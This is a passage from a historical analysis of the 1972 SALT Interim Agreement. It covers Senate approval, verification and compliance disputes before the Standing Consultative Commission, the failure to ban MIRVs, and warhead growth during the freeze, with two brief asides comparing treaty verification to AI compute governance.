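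Jackson's amendment did not legally bind the president. Hollings called it "only advisory", and J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said the president would do as he pleased. But a successor treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and 56 senators had voted for Jackson's language. Any 34 of them could defeat a treaty with unequal ceilings if they held to his reading. The easiest successor would have been a permanent version of the 1972 limits, and the amendment made that almost impossible politically. In the next treaty, the Soviets would have to give up the lead that they believed compensated them for American bombers and bases.

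### Was this route quicker or easier?

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 69 days after signature, but the joint resolution approving the freeze took 127 days to become law. Because the two accords had to take effect together, the treaty did not enter into force until 61 days after the Senate vote.

Involving a second house caused some of the delay, but the fight over Jackson's amendment caused most of it. In a transcript held at the Ford Library, Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader and a co-sponsor of the amendment, explains that it was causing "a blockage" in efforts to agree on a time limit for debate. On 12 September Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, moved to force an end to debate. Under the Senate's rules at the time, this required two-thirds of the senators voting, a threshold that a 55–32 majority on another bill failed to meet that October. The resolution therefore had to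 clear a two-thirds vote after all, and the motion passed easily, 76 to 15.

In the end, the administration didn't need the lower threshold. The resolution passed the Senate 88–2, the same margin as the ABM Treaty, and a treaty would have needed only 60 of those 90 votes. But the Senate voted after Jackson had won his amendment, so the result doesn't show how it would have voted on the original agreement. The amendment's 44 sponsors could have blocked a treaty if they had voted together, and senators can attach conditions to treaties too. Submitting the freeze as a treaty would probably have led to a similar demand for equality, perhaps a stronger one.

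The content of the two accords explains their different treatment better than the procedure does. Hollings said he voted for the ABM Treaty because it set equal limits and would vote against the freeze because it did not.

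## Did both sides keep to it?

As far as American intelligence could tell, the Soviet Union never had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. But in 1976 it missed a deadline for dismantling old launchers, and it deployed a missile that American negotiators had tried and failed to ban. Americans argued for years about whether this was cheating.

### Checking without inspectors

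Under Article V of the *Interim Agreement*, each side verified the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Neither had a right to inspect anything on the other's territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The second promise did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under covers could continue to do so.

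The agreement counted launchers because they were easier to monitor than missiles. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, explained this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a secret 1979 hearing, later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*. He said American officials had switched from trying to limit missiles to trying to limit launchers around 1966 because their sensors could monitor launchers more easily. A silo stays in one place and takes so long to build that satellites pass over it many times during construction. Missile submarines are built in a few known shipyards and must go to sea for trials.

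A missile can sit in a warehouse, and a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside. Analysts learned about new missiles slowly, mainly from test flights. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19, a new ICBM, in April 1973, but Raymond McCrory of the CIA told senators that analysts could not measure its volume with any precision until later.

Satellites could also find a silo without showing what it was for. In early 1973 the Soviet Union began building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. If they were for ICBMs, they broke Article I. Nixon raised them with Brezhnev that June, and the Soviet government replied that they were launch-control facilities, protected bunkers from which crews would fire the missiles in other silos. A Pentagon paper on this and other disputes, which President Gerald Ford approved (Connor 1976, *SALT Compliance*), estimated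 that there might eventually be about 150 of these silos, equal to 9 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force. American analysts came to believe the Soviet explanation, but they could find no feature that would prevent the silos from being converted to hold missiles later, and the Soviets would not add one. The United States closed the matter in early 1977. AI data centres pose a similar problem, because a satellite can photograph the building but not the training run.

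The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) is generally hostile to the Soviet case, and notes that the silos had launcher-type suspension and doors designed to blow away. Even so, the paper finds it implausible that the Soviets would have risked installing 150 illegal missiles when they knew the United States would notice.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

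Article VI sent compliance questions to the Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The Commission had no judge and held no votes. If one side raised a question and found the other's answer unsatisfactory, it could only keep complaining, respond with its own weapons programmes or leave the agreement.

On the American side, officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies reviewed the intelligence, and the president then decided whether to raise each question. The Commission spent most of its time on practical work, such as agreeing how to dismantle a silo. It took up compliance complaints in earnest only at a special session in early 1975, which the United States requested.

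The meetings were private. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, thought this made them useful, because Soviet officials would tolerate accusations in Geneva that they would have resented in public. He said the word "cheating" did come up. But secrecy also made it harder to reassure Americans. Senator Muskie observed that people were more inclined to believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance that all was well. In the paper in Connor's memorandum, the Pentagon admitted that the government's reluctance to share the facts may have fed rumours.

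Buchheim also said that the Soviets insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received, so the number each side raised is a poor guide to who behaved worse.

### Heavy missiles

Article II barred new heavy missiles from light-missile silos but didn't define "heavy". The American delegation had wanted to set the threshold at about 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets refused because they already knew how big the SS-19 would be.

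When the Americans then considered stating their own definition, Brezhnev objected that a unilateral statement "would look like one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in Washington," according to the Office of the Historian's record of his talks with Nixon. The American delegation issued one anyway on 26 May 1972. It said the United States would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, and that it expected the Soviet side to take this into account. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

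By early 1975 the Soviet Union was installing SS-19s, which carried MIRVs, in silos built for light missiles. The Pentagon paper put the SS-19's volume at about 50 per cent more than the SS-11's. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 figures, 69 cubic metres for the SS-11 and about 100 for the SS-19, imply about 45 per cent. By either estimate, the SS-19 was a heavy missile under the American definition.

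When the United States complained in the Commission, Soviet officials answered that the agreement limited launchers and that the two sides had settled the question in 1972. In April 1975 the two commissioners left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who eventually made the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile, and the Soviet Union kept its SS-19s.

American negotiators had some warning, because a Soviet adviser told an American adviser during SALT I that a missile bigger than the SS-11 was coming. According to Graybeal, the limit on silo size was meant to keep the much larger SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and "no one should have dreamed" that it would also stop the SS-19. But Kissinger was more reassuring in Washington. The Heritage Foundation's 1979 review quotes him telling a White House briefing in June 1972 that the agreement prohibited converting light missiles into heavy ones,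 and that the silo limit reinforced that ban. Members of Congress could reasonably have thought they were approving a stricter agreement than the one the Soviets had signed.

### How much larger could a silo become?

When Kissinger asked Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, whether he would accept the limit of 10 to 15 per cent, Gromyko replied, "In general, we are," according to the State Department's record of the Moscow talks.

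A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is π × (diameter ÷ 2)² × depth. Because the formula squares the diameter, widening a silo by a given percentage adds more volume than deepening it by the same percentage. A 15 per cent increase in diameter multiplies the volume by 1.15², or about 1.32. Increasing both diameter and depth by 15 per cent multiplies it by 1.15³, or about 1.52.

| What changes | Extra volume at 10 per cent | Extra volume at 15 per cent |
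|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Diameter only | 21 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Both | 33 per cent | 52 per cent |

The agreed text referred only to "the present dimensions" and did not settle whether a silo could grow by 15 per cent in one dimension or in both. Paul Nitze told Congress in 1972 that the negotiations had made it clear that a silo could grow by the full 15 per cent in one dimension, or perhaps by some combination, but not by 15 per cent in both.

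American intelligence found no silo that had grown beyond the limit. The Soviets fitted the larger missile mainly by using the space better. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 study cites the defence analyst Colin Gray on a further method, cold launch, which the SS-19 did not use. In a cold launch, compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo before its engine ignites, so the silo needs less room around the missile for exhaust. Gray estimated that this could increase the silo's usable diameter by up to half, which would allow a missile of the same length to have up to 2.25 times the volume.

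### What unilateral statements achieved

The United States also wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, which are hard to count because they can move between photographs. It dropped the proposal on 20 May 1972 to finish the agreement. The US delegation instead declared that deploying such missiles during the freeze would be "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement.

The Soviet Union tested a mobile ICBM, the SS-16. It also deployed the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile that used the SS-16's first two stages. The State Department's July 1979 compliance report said the Soviets had not deployed any mobile ICBMs. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Senator John Glenn cited a magazine report that 40 SS-16s were in place, but the government removed McCrory's reply from the published transcript. Critics also feared that the Soviets could convert the SS-20 to intercontinental range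 by adding fuel or another stage. The State Department had seen no such conversion and expected to detect the test flights that one would require.

If the Soviets did hold back the SS-16, the American statement may have helped, or they may have had other reasons. Graybeal said he could not tell. He and Buchheim agreed that such statements did not bind the other side, and Graybeal warned the senators not to mistake silence for consent.

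A unilateral statement could also help the other side. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", and in April 1972 the United States published its own interpretation of the phrase, which exempted radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. In 1973 and 1974 American sensors detected what seemed to be the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, tracking ballistic missiles in flight. When the United States complained, the Soviets cited the American statement and said they were using the radar for measurement.

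Even so, the radar activity stopped at about the time the United States complained, while SS-19 deployment continued. The difference may be that both governments had signed the ban on radar testing, vague as it was. Graybeal defended such vague wording because a precise limit invites the other side to design a weapon just inside it. The radar case is weaker evidence for his view than it first appears, because the Soviets had already run more than a dozen tests, enough to get the information they wanted, according to the Heritage Foundation's 1978 study.

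### The complaints and how they ended

Graybeal's list for the committee contains eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. Several concern the ABM Treaty, which the same Commission oversaw.

| Complaint | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile fields | United States | Americans accepted the Soviet explanation in 1977 |
| Growing concealment of weapons work | United States | Americans saw the growth stop and dropped the matter in 1975 |
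| Size of the SS-19 | United States | Moved to SALT II |
| SA-5 radar tests | United States | Activity stopped in 1975 |
| Late dismantling of old ICBM launchers | United States | Soviets admitted the delay and later caught up |
| Net over a test silo | United States | Soviets denied a breach but removed the net |
| ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | United States | Soviets confirmed that the site was a test range |
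| Inaccurate report on dismantling ABM test launchers | United States | Americans asked for accurate reports in future |
| Shelters over Minuteman silos | Soviet Union | Americans made them smaller in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
| Old Atlas and Titan I launchers | Soviet Union | Americans supplied information; SALT II exempted the launchers |
| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Soviet Union | Americans explained its purpose |
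| Dismantling of the Malmstrom ABM site | Soviet Union | Americans showed photographs |
| Press leaks about the Commission | Soviet Union | Soviets dropped the matter in 1975 but raised it again in 1978 |

The late dismantling was the clearest Soviet breach. Procedures that Kissinger and Gromyko signed on 3 July 1974 gave the Soviet Union four months from the start of a new submarine's sea trials to dismantle the old launchers that the submarine's launchers replaced. The Soviets had to dismantle each old launcher thoroughly enough that restoring it would take at least as long as building a new one.

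In August 1975 the Soviets passed 740 submarine launchers, the point at which the replacement rule took effect. American analysts expected them to report six extra launchers to the Commission, but they reported 23, and the CIA later confirmed the higher number. By early 1976 they had 51 old launchers to dismantle and had missed the deadline on 41. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to start any more sea trials of replacement submarines until they had.

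The State Department reported that the Soviets kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work lasted until October and that the Soviets had lied in June. Graybeal told the senators that missing the four-month deadline was a clear violation of a binding document, and the only violation he knew of. But neither he nor McCrory believed that the Soviets had ever had too many usable launchers. The published transcript omits parts of their answers and does not show which completion date was right.

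Graybeal considered the Minuteman shelters the only legitimate Soviet complaint. From 1973, American crews put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over silos while strengthening the silos and modernising the missiles. Each shelter stayed in place for ten days to four weeks. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, which was probably true, but they also hid silos where it might be installing missiles with MIRVs. In 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The Soviets still objected, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979.

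The Soviet complaint about Atlas and Titan I concerned 177 launchers that the United States had retired by 1966. The United States had since sold or leased most of the sites, and Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised the issue mainly to offset American complaints. Buchheim was less dismissive. He told the senators that some of the launchers were substantially intact, and that the United States had not dismantled them as thoroughly as it now required the Soviets to dismantle theirs. He said Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys."

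### Cheating or loopholes?

Melvin Laird, who had defended the agreement as Secretary of Defense in 1972, became one of its harshest critics. He wrote in the December 1977 *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties with the United States. A more careful 1978 study by the Heritage Foundation argues that the individual breaches matter less than the pattern, in which the Soviets did as they liked until the United States objected, and stopped only when they had little to lose by stopping. It also reports that they had 64 modern missile submarines at sea, two above the limit. The Carter administration replied that the extra boats did not count because they had not yet begun sea trials.

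Cyrus Vance, President Jimmy Carter's Secretary of State, gave the Senate the opposite verdict in February 1978. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a news article from that time, his report admitted that the Soviets had taken full advantage of loopholes but found no clear-cut violation. The Pentagon paper had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier, saying that the SS-19 showed "utter disregard" for the American statement and might have circumvented Article II, but had not breached it. Graybeal said more bluntly that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that the Soviets cared only about the letter.

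Laird's charge is far too strong given this record. The agreement's text supports Vance and Graybeal on the SS-19, though both had reasons to judge the Soviets generously. Vance wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and Graybeal was defending his own work. The Soviets did not cheat by ignoring the American definition, because they had openly rejected it before signing. Their delay in dismantling did breach an agreed rule, but the breach was limited and they admitted it.

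The record changed what Americans expected from the next treaty. In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*, a congressional committee that studied how well the United States could monitor SALT II predicted that the Soviet Union would exploit any ambiguity as far as it could. The committee still considered the Commission a valuable place to resolve disputes. In June 1972 Kissinger had warned that exploiting the agreement through "legalistic interpretations" would threaten the whole new relationship with Moscow. When the Soviets did so with the SS-19, the United States complained but stayed in the agreement and kept negotiating.

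## Did the freeze slow the arms race or redirect it?

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union together added about 4,600 warheads to their missiles, mostly by fitting MIRVs. Whether the freeze did much good depends on what the two sides would have built without it, and on whether they could have banned MIRVs while there was still time.

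### How a MIRVed missile works

An ordinary long-range missile burns its rocket stages for a few minutes and then releases one warhead, which coasts through space and falls on its target. A missile with MIRVs has a small extra stage, often called a bus, that carries several warheads. After the main rockets burn out, the bus turns to the right angle and releases the first warhead, then fires small thrusters to change its speed and direction slightly before releasing the next. The warheads still have thousands of kilometres to coast, so small differences at release send them to targets far apart.

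An older design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), scattered its warheads around a single target. The American Polaris A-3 submarine missile carried up to three such warheads. Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council note in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) that many tables count all the warheads on such a missile as one.

MIRVs let a missile attack more targets with less total explosive power. The Minuteman II carried one warhead with the force of a little over a million tons of TNT. Its successor, the Minuteman III, carried up to three warheads of 170,000 tons each, so it could attack three targets with less than half the total explosive power.

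Putting several warheads on each missile (MIRVing) favors the side that strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, called the silo-based MIRVed missile a "good killer, but not a good survivor" (quoted in Kieninger's 2016 study of American MIRV policy, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

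American intelligence concluded in 1968 that it could detect MIRV flight tests but could not later tell a MIRVed missile from an ordinary one. Without inspectors, a ban therefore had to come before the tests were finished. (A cap on training compute has a similar gap, because rising algorithmic efficiency lets developers get more capability from the same compute.)

### Why the two governments did not ban MIRVs

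Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Officials justified it mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences with many warheads arriving together. McNamara and the State Department opposed the programme because they expected the Soviet Union to copy it. In January 1967 State Department officials proposed banning tests of all new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, replied that the United States could not verify such a ban without inspectors on Soviet territory.

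The first American MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968, days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia postponed the arms talks. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, argues in *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, that the postponement gave the United States time to develop a usable MIRV five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and that SALT therefore placed no limits on MIRVs.

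The delay is only part of the explanation. According to Kieninger, the United States had flown only seven MIRV tests of Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year. Nixon could still have stopped the testing. Senator Brooke had urged him in April to propose a joint moratorium, and 45 members of Congress warned in June that the "nuclear genie" would soon be out of the bottle. Kissinger advised against a moratorium because it would limit Nixon's options.

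Smith, who also ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a broader plan, called "Stop Where We Are", to freeze launchers and ban MIRVs and missile defences together. Two members of Kissinger's own staff came to like it, and Laird briefly agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. In mid-1969 Smith told the National Security Council that if an agreement left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." Nixon did not let him present the plan to the Soviets, so we cannot know whether they would have accepted it.

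When the preliminary talks opened that November, Nixon would not let Smith's delegation ask the Soviets about MIRVs. He had told Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". The Soviet delegation did not raise them either. Smith later suggested that the Soviets had expected Congress to pressure the Americans into raising the issue first.

By the spring of 1970, Nixon needed to show Congress that he had tried to limit strategic weapons. The Senate had voted 72–6 for Senator Edward Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate halt to their deployment. In April, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a MIRV ban on terms that favored itself.

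| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American proposal for a MIRV ban would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing the weapon, while the United States, which had nearly finished its own tests, could have kept producing MIRVs and stored them in case the ban collapsed. The Soviet proposal would have made the United States stop producing a weapon it had nearly ready, while letting the Soviet Union continue testing until it caught up.

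The White House blamed the failure on Soviet terms. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, explain that the United States had wanted to limit the activities easiest to verify, while the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the inspections this would require. The notes were right about the need for inspections. A declassified American analysis published by the National Security Archive found that a ban on deployment alone would need "highly intrusive random on-site inspection" of missiles in service, which the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

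But the American proposal banned testing as well, and sensors could detect tests without inspectors. The State Department, Smith's agency and Kissinger's scientific advisers all thought the United States could monitor a full ban without inspections. So did the president's General Advisory Committee on arms control, led by the lawyer John McCloy. In June 1970 McCloy told Nixon that the inspection demand exposed the United States to the charge that its offer was unreasonable, and that the country was heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". In a later paper, also published by the National Security Archive, his committee suggested adding a ban on flight tests to the Soviet proposal. It noted that the United States had never offered such a ban without inspections.

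Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger included the inspection demand to make sure the Soviets said no. That is probably right about their motives, although the Joint Chiefs had been making the same demand since 1967. The Soviet offer was also one-sided, but the United States had more room to compromise because it was ahead and its own experts had explained how to make a ban verifiable.

By the time McCloy's committee proposed combining the two bans, the opportunity had nearly passed. The United States finished its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970 and put its first Minuteman III missiles on alert that August. A ban on tests alone would then have affected only the Soviet Union, and a full ban would have required the United States to withdraw missiles already in their silos.

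### The same launchers with more warheads

The American conversion took about eight years and added no launchers. The Air Force put Minuteman III in 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman silos. The Navy put Poseidon missiles in 31 of its 41 missile submarines, each of which had 16 tubes. The Naval Submarine League says a Poseidon could carry ten warheads. The table gives the resulting warhead totals, calculated from the numbers of missiles and their usual loads, with each Polaris missile counted as one warhead. Ten of the Minuteman II missiles carried radio transmitters for emergency orders instead of warheads.

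| | Launchers | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Minuteman silos left with one warhead | 450 | 440 | 440 |
| Minuteman silos given Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Submarine tubes left with Polaris | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Submarine tubes given Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,700 | 7,264 |

The United States more than quadrupled its missile warheads while keeping the 1,710 launchers it started with. Poseidon missiles accounted for about four-fifths of the increase.

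Published warhead counts vary widely, so it is safest to compare the two countries using a single source. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, gave figures of about 5,900 American missile warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The Pentagon's published figures for the same summer, which include bombers, were 5,700 and 2,500. The next table uses year-end figures from the earlier edition of Norris and Cochran's study, *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946–1989*. The Soviet launcher totals are sums of the rows above them because the study's printed totals do not add up.

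| | US, 1972 | US, 1977 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 1,433 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 503 | 972 |
| Bombers | 457 | 382 | 157 | 157 |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,167 | 2,092 | 2,207 | 2,562 |
| ICBM warheads | 1,644 | 2,144 | 1,547 | 2,363 |
| SLBM warheads | 2,384 | 4,832 | 458 | 1,311 |
| Bomber weapons | 3,845 | 3,834 | 568 | 568 |
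| All warheads and bombs | 7,873 | 10,810 | 2,573 | 4,242 |

The Soviet figures are American estimates that assume each MIRVed missile carried its full load of warheads. The Soviet total of 972 submarine launchers in 1977 is above the agreement's ceiling of 950, apparently because it includes launchers on old diesel-powered boats that the agreement did not count.

Over the five years, Soviet missile launchers rose by 355, to 2,405, as the Soviet Union completed submarines that the freeze allowed. American missile warheads rose by 2,948 and Soviet ones by 1,669. The American lead in warheads and bombs grew from 5,300 to 6,568. The Pentagon's lower figures also show a growing lead, from 3,200 in mid-1972 to 5,100 in September 1977. The administration succeeded if its aim was to stay ahead in warheads while the freeze lasted.

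By the end of 1977, the United States had lost its lead in ICBM warheads, the ones that mattered most for a first strike. By the end of 1979, the Soviet Union had 4,186 to the American 2,144, even though it had reduced its ICBM launchers from 1,587 in 1974 to 1,398. Large Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the American Minuteman III. Norris and Cochran give maximum loads of four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and eight for the first MIRVed version of the SS-18, which later carried ten.

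Warhead totals also overstate what the United States gained from Poseidon. James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, called it "not a very good weapon", according to the OSD Historical Office. Poseidon's small warheads were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. They could still destroy cities and bases in retaliation, and submarines are hard to find, so Poseidon strengthened deterrence without adding much to the danger of a first strike. Most Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, which made them more threatening to American silos and more exposed to attack.

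### Weapons programmes that gained from the freeze

The administration asked Congress to approve the freeze and pay for new weapons at the same time. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* list two ways Congress could help: approving the agreements early and giving "strong support" to the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and the missile defence of Washington. The administration reasoned that the Soviets would bargain more seriously over a permanent treaty if they could see new American weapons coming.

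Trident was the most important of these. Its first missile's range of 4,000 nautical miles would let American submarines hide in about 35 million square miles of ocean instead of 4 million. The notes also describe how the United States could, if needed, quickly add nearly 1,000 warheads by putting MIRVs on the remaining Minuteman missiles, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on its submarines by accepting a shorter missile range. About 280 B-52 bombers would be able to carry up to 20 short-range attack missiles each.

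The Joint Chiefs had been warning that the nuclear balance was shifting towards Moscow, according to Poole (2013), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1969–1972*. During the negotiations, their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, sent Laird their minimum requirements. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)* records that they wanted a combined ceiling on the ICBMs and SLBMs in operation on 8 July 1971, or as soon afterwards as the two sides could agree. The final agreement was looser, since it let the Soviet Union finish launchers under construction in May 1972.

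After the signing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that their support depended on assurances that the government would maintain good intelligence on Soviet compliance, modernise the forces that the agreement allowed, and continue vigorous research and development. The agreement thus came with a promise of continued spending on arms.

Cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that carry a warhead, fit Smith's warning best. The Interim Agreement covered only ballistic missiles, and in 1972 the United States announced it would develop a long-range cruise missile for submarines. These weapons were even harder to count than MIRVs. An observer could not reliably tell a cruise missile's range, or whether its warhead was nuclear, from its appearance, flight tests or the vessel that carried it. The United States later developed versions for aircraft, and by the end of 1989 its B-52s carried 1,600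 of them.

The administration was already planning Trident and the B-1, so Kieninger's claim that the agreement "forced" it to put more money into strategic weapons goes too far for those two programmes. The freeze did give their supporters a better argument, because a senator who worried about the unequal launcher ceilings could vote for the agreement and the weapons together. The argument did not always work. Carter cancelled the B-1, and the Heritage Foundation notes that of the three programmes Laird had named as necessary in 1972, only Trident remained when the freeze expired in 1977.

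Trident was also late. According to the briefing notes, its submarine would be ready to deploy when the agreement period ended in 1977. The Navy put the new missile on an older submarine in October 1979, but the first Trident submarine did not go on patrol until October 1982. The Soviet Union therefore faced less American pressure in 1977 than Kissinger had expected.

### What might have happened without the freeze

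According to the American briefing notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and would have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, with more than 1,000 launchers. The freeze allowed 62 submarines and 950 launchers. At 16 per submarine, the forecast fleet would have had 1,280 to 1,360 launchers, so the freeze would have prevented 330 to 410. The real number was probably lower, because some newer Soviet submarines had fewer launchers.

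The forecast for land-based missiles was much less certain. "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers," according to the notes. If so, the ban on new silos only confirmed a decision the Soviets had already made.

Earlier forecasts suggest how far to trust these numbers. At the end of 1966, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968, but it already had 701 by the end of 1967, by Norris and Cochran's count. According to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), an official on Kissinger's staff later reported a projection of 1,100 to 1,500 launchers by 1970, and the Soviet Union ended that year with 1,361. That projection was correct, but its range was 400 launchers wide for a date only two years ahead. A five-year forecast could easily have missed by several hundred in either direction.

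On these estimates, the freeze kept a few hundred Soviet launchers out of service while the two sides added more than ten times as many warheads. This comparison somewhat understates the freeze's effect, because a launcher that neither side builds cannot later hold a MIRVed missile. Senator Dominick had feared that the Soviet Union might double its force of about 313 heavy SS-9s. If it had done so and then replaced them all with eight-warhead SS-18s, the extra silos alone could have held about 2,500 warheads, more than the whole Soviet ICBM force carried at the end of 1977. Dominick's fear may have been exaggerated, but the ban on new heavy launchers ruled out such a doubling and was probably the most valuable limit in the agreement.

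MIRVs would almost certainly have spread without the freeze. The United States had MIRVs in service 21 months before Nixon signed the agreement, which did not change American plans. The CIA saw what it thought were the first signs of a Soviet programme in June 1969. Soviet engineers were testing MIRVs by the summer of 1973, so they must have been developing them well before the Moscow summit. Soviet deployment began in 1974 or 1975.

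A freeze could have slowed the Soviet programme only if it had come with a ban on tests. Administration witnesses nevertheless gave the Senate some hope that the programme would progress slowly. Lieutenant General Royal Allison of the SALT delegation told Jackson that he did not expect the Soviets to fit MIRVs to all their SS-9s, though he called this speculation. Smith saw no possibility that the Soviets could destroy anything like 95 per cent of American ICBMs within five years. The Heritage Foundation treats the Soviet deployments as proof that such assurances were wrong. The deployments count against Allison, but Smith was talking about a nearly complete first strike, and MIRVs alone did not give the Soviets that ability. Smith's own agency had predicted in 1969 that the SS-9 could carry eight warheads by 1978, which was very close to what its successor did.

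The freeze probably made it harder for the United States to stop deploying MIRVs. The United States had originally wanted them to overwhelm Soviet defences, which the ABM Treaty now limited. Judging by the warhead totals, it had converted only about 300 of the 550 silos and 12 of the 31 submarines by the end of 1972, yet it went on to convert nearly all the rest. By then the administration had a different reason for wanting the warheads. It had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union and was telling Congress that American warheads made up the difference, so giving up MIRVs would have meant losing its main argument for the agreement.

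Kissinger changed his mind sooner than his public statements suggest. In June 1972 he told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. By March 1973 he had told an American negotiator that equal numbers of MIRVs on both sides would make it "a first strike world again". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles for the rest of the freeze, while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. In private, Kissinger called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the implications of a world with MIRVs.

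### How participants and historians have judged it

Smith meant his remark about permitted channels as a warning, but some American officials wanted that result. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive Arms Control*, argues from newly opened archives that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong. In this account, Nixon, Kissinger and Laird balanced their competitive aims with the views of officials who wanted cooperation, and gave Congress a case that both groups could support. Maurer's earlier article, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims a government may have in such talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. A single agreement can serve more than one.

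This reading fits the evidence better than the view that Nixon and Kissinger overlooked MIRVs, because they protected the programme for three years against Congress, the State Department and their own advisers. It also explains why an administration that wanted an arms agreement asked for more weapons at the same time. If it is right, the policy should be judged by whether the advantage lasted. The United States was ahead in total warheads throughout the freeze, but it lost its lead in ICBM warheads within about five years, and the larger Soviet missiles had room for more warheads. Kieninger calls the policy self-defeating for that reason, and argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up.

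Nitze and Jackson thought the agreement limited the wrong thing. Nitze wanted to reduce throw-weight, or payload, because it limits how many warheads of a given size a missile can carry. Limiting throw-weight would have restrained MIRVs, which limiting silos could not do. It would also have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union, which had the larger missiles, so the Soviets had little reason to accept it without large American concessions. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes Nixon and Kissinger as indifferent to such details.

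Jackson predicted that the accords would speed up the technological arms race. He was largely right about what happened next, although MIRVs were coming anyway. His remedy, equal numbers of launchers, would not have prevented the race, because two countries with equal numbers can still compete to put more warheads on them. An analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy makes the critics' case more precisely, arguing that the main threat came from ordinary improvements in Soviet forces, "which the agreements seem to encourage". The Soviet programme began before the freeze, so "permit" would be a better word than "encourage".

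Garthoff, who helped negotiate the Interim Agreement, writes that, unlike the ABM Treaty, it "was not significant as an arms control measure". He gives the wider SALT process more credit because it showed that adversaries could agree on limits, protected satellite monitoring from interference, and helped bridge the years until the strategic arms reduction treaties (START) of the early 1990s.

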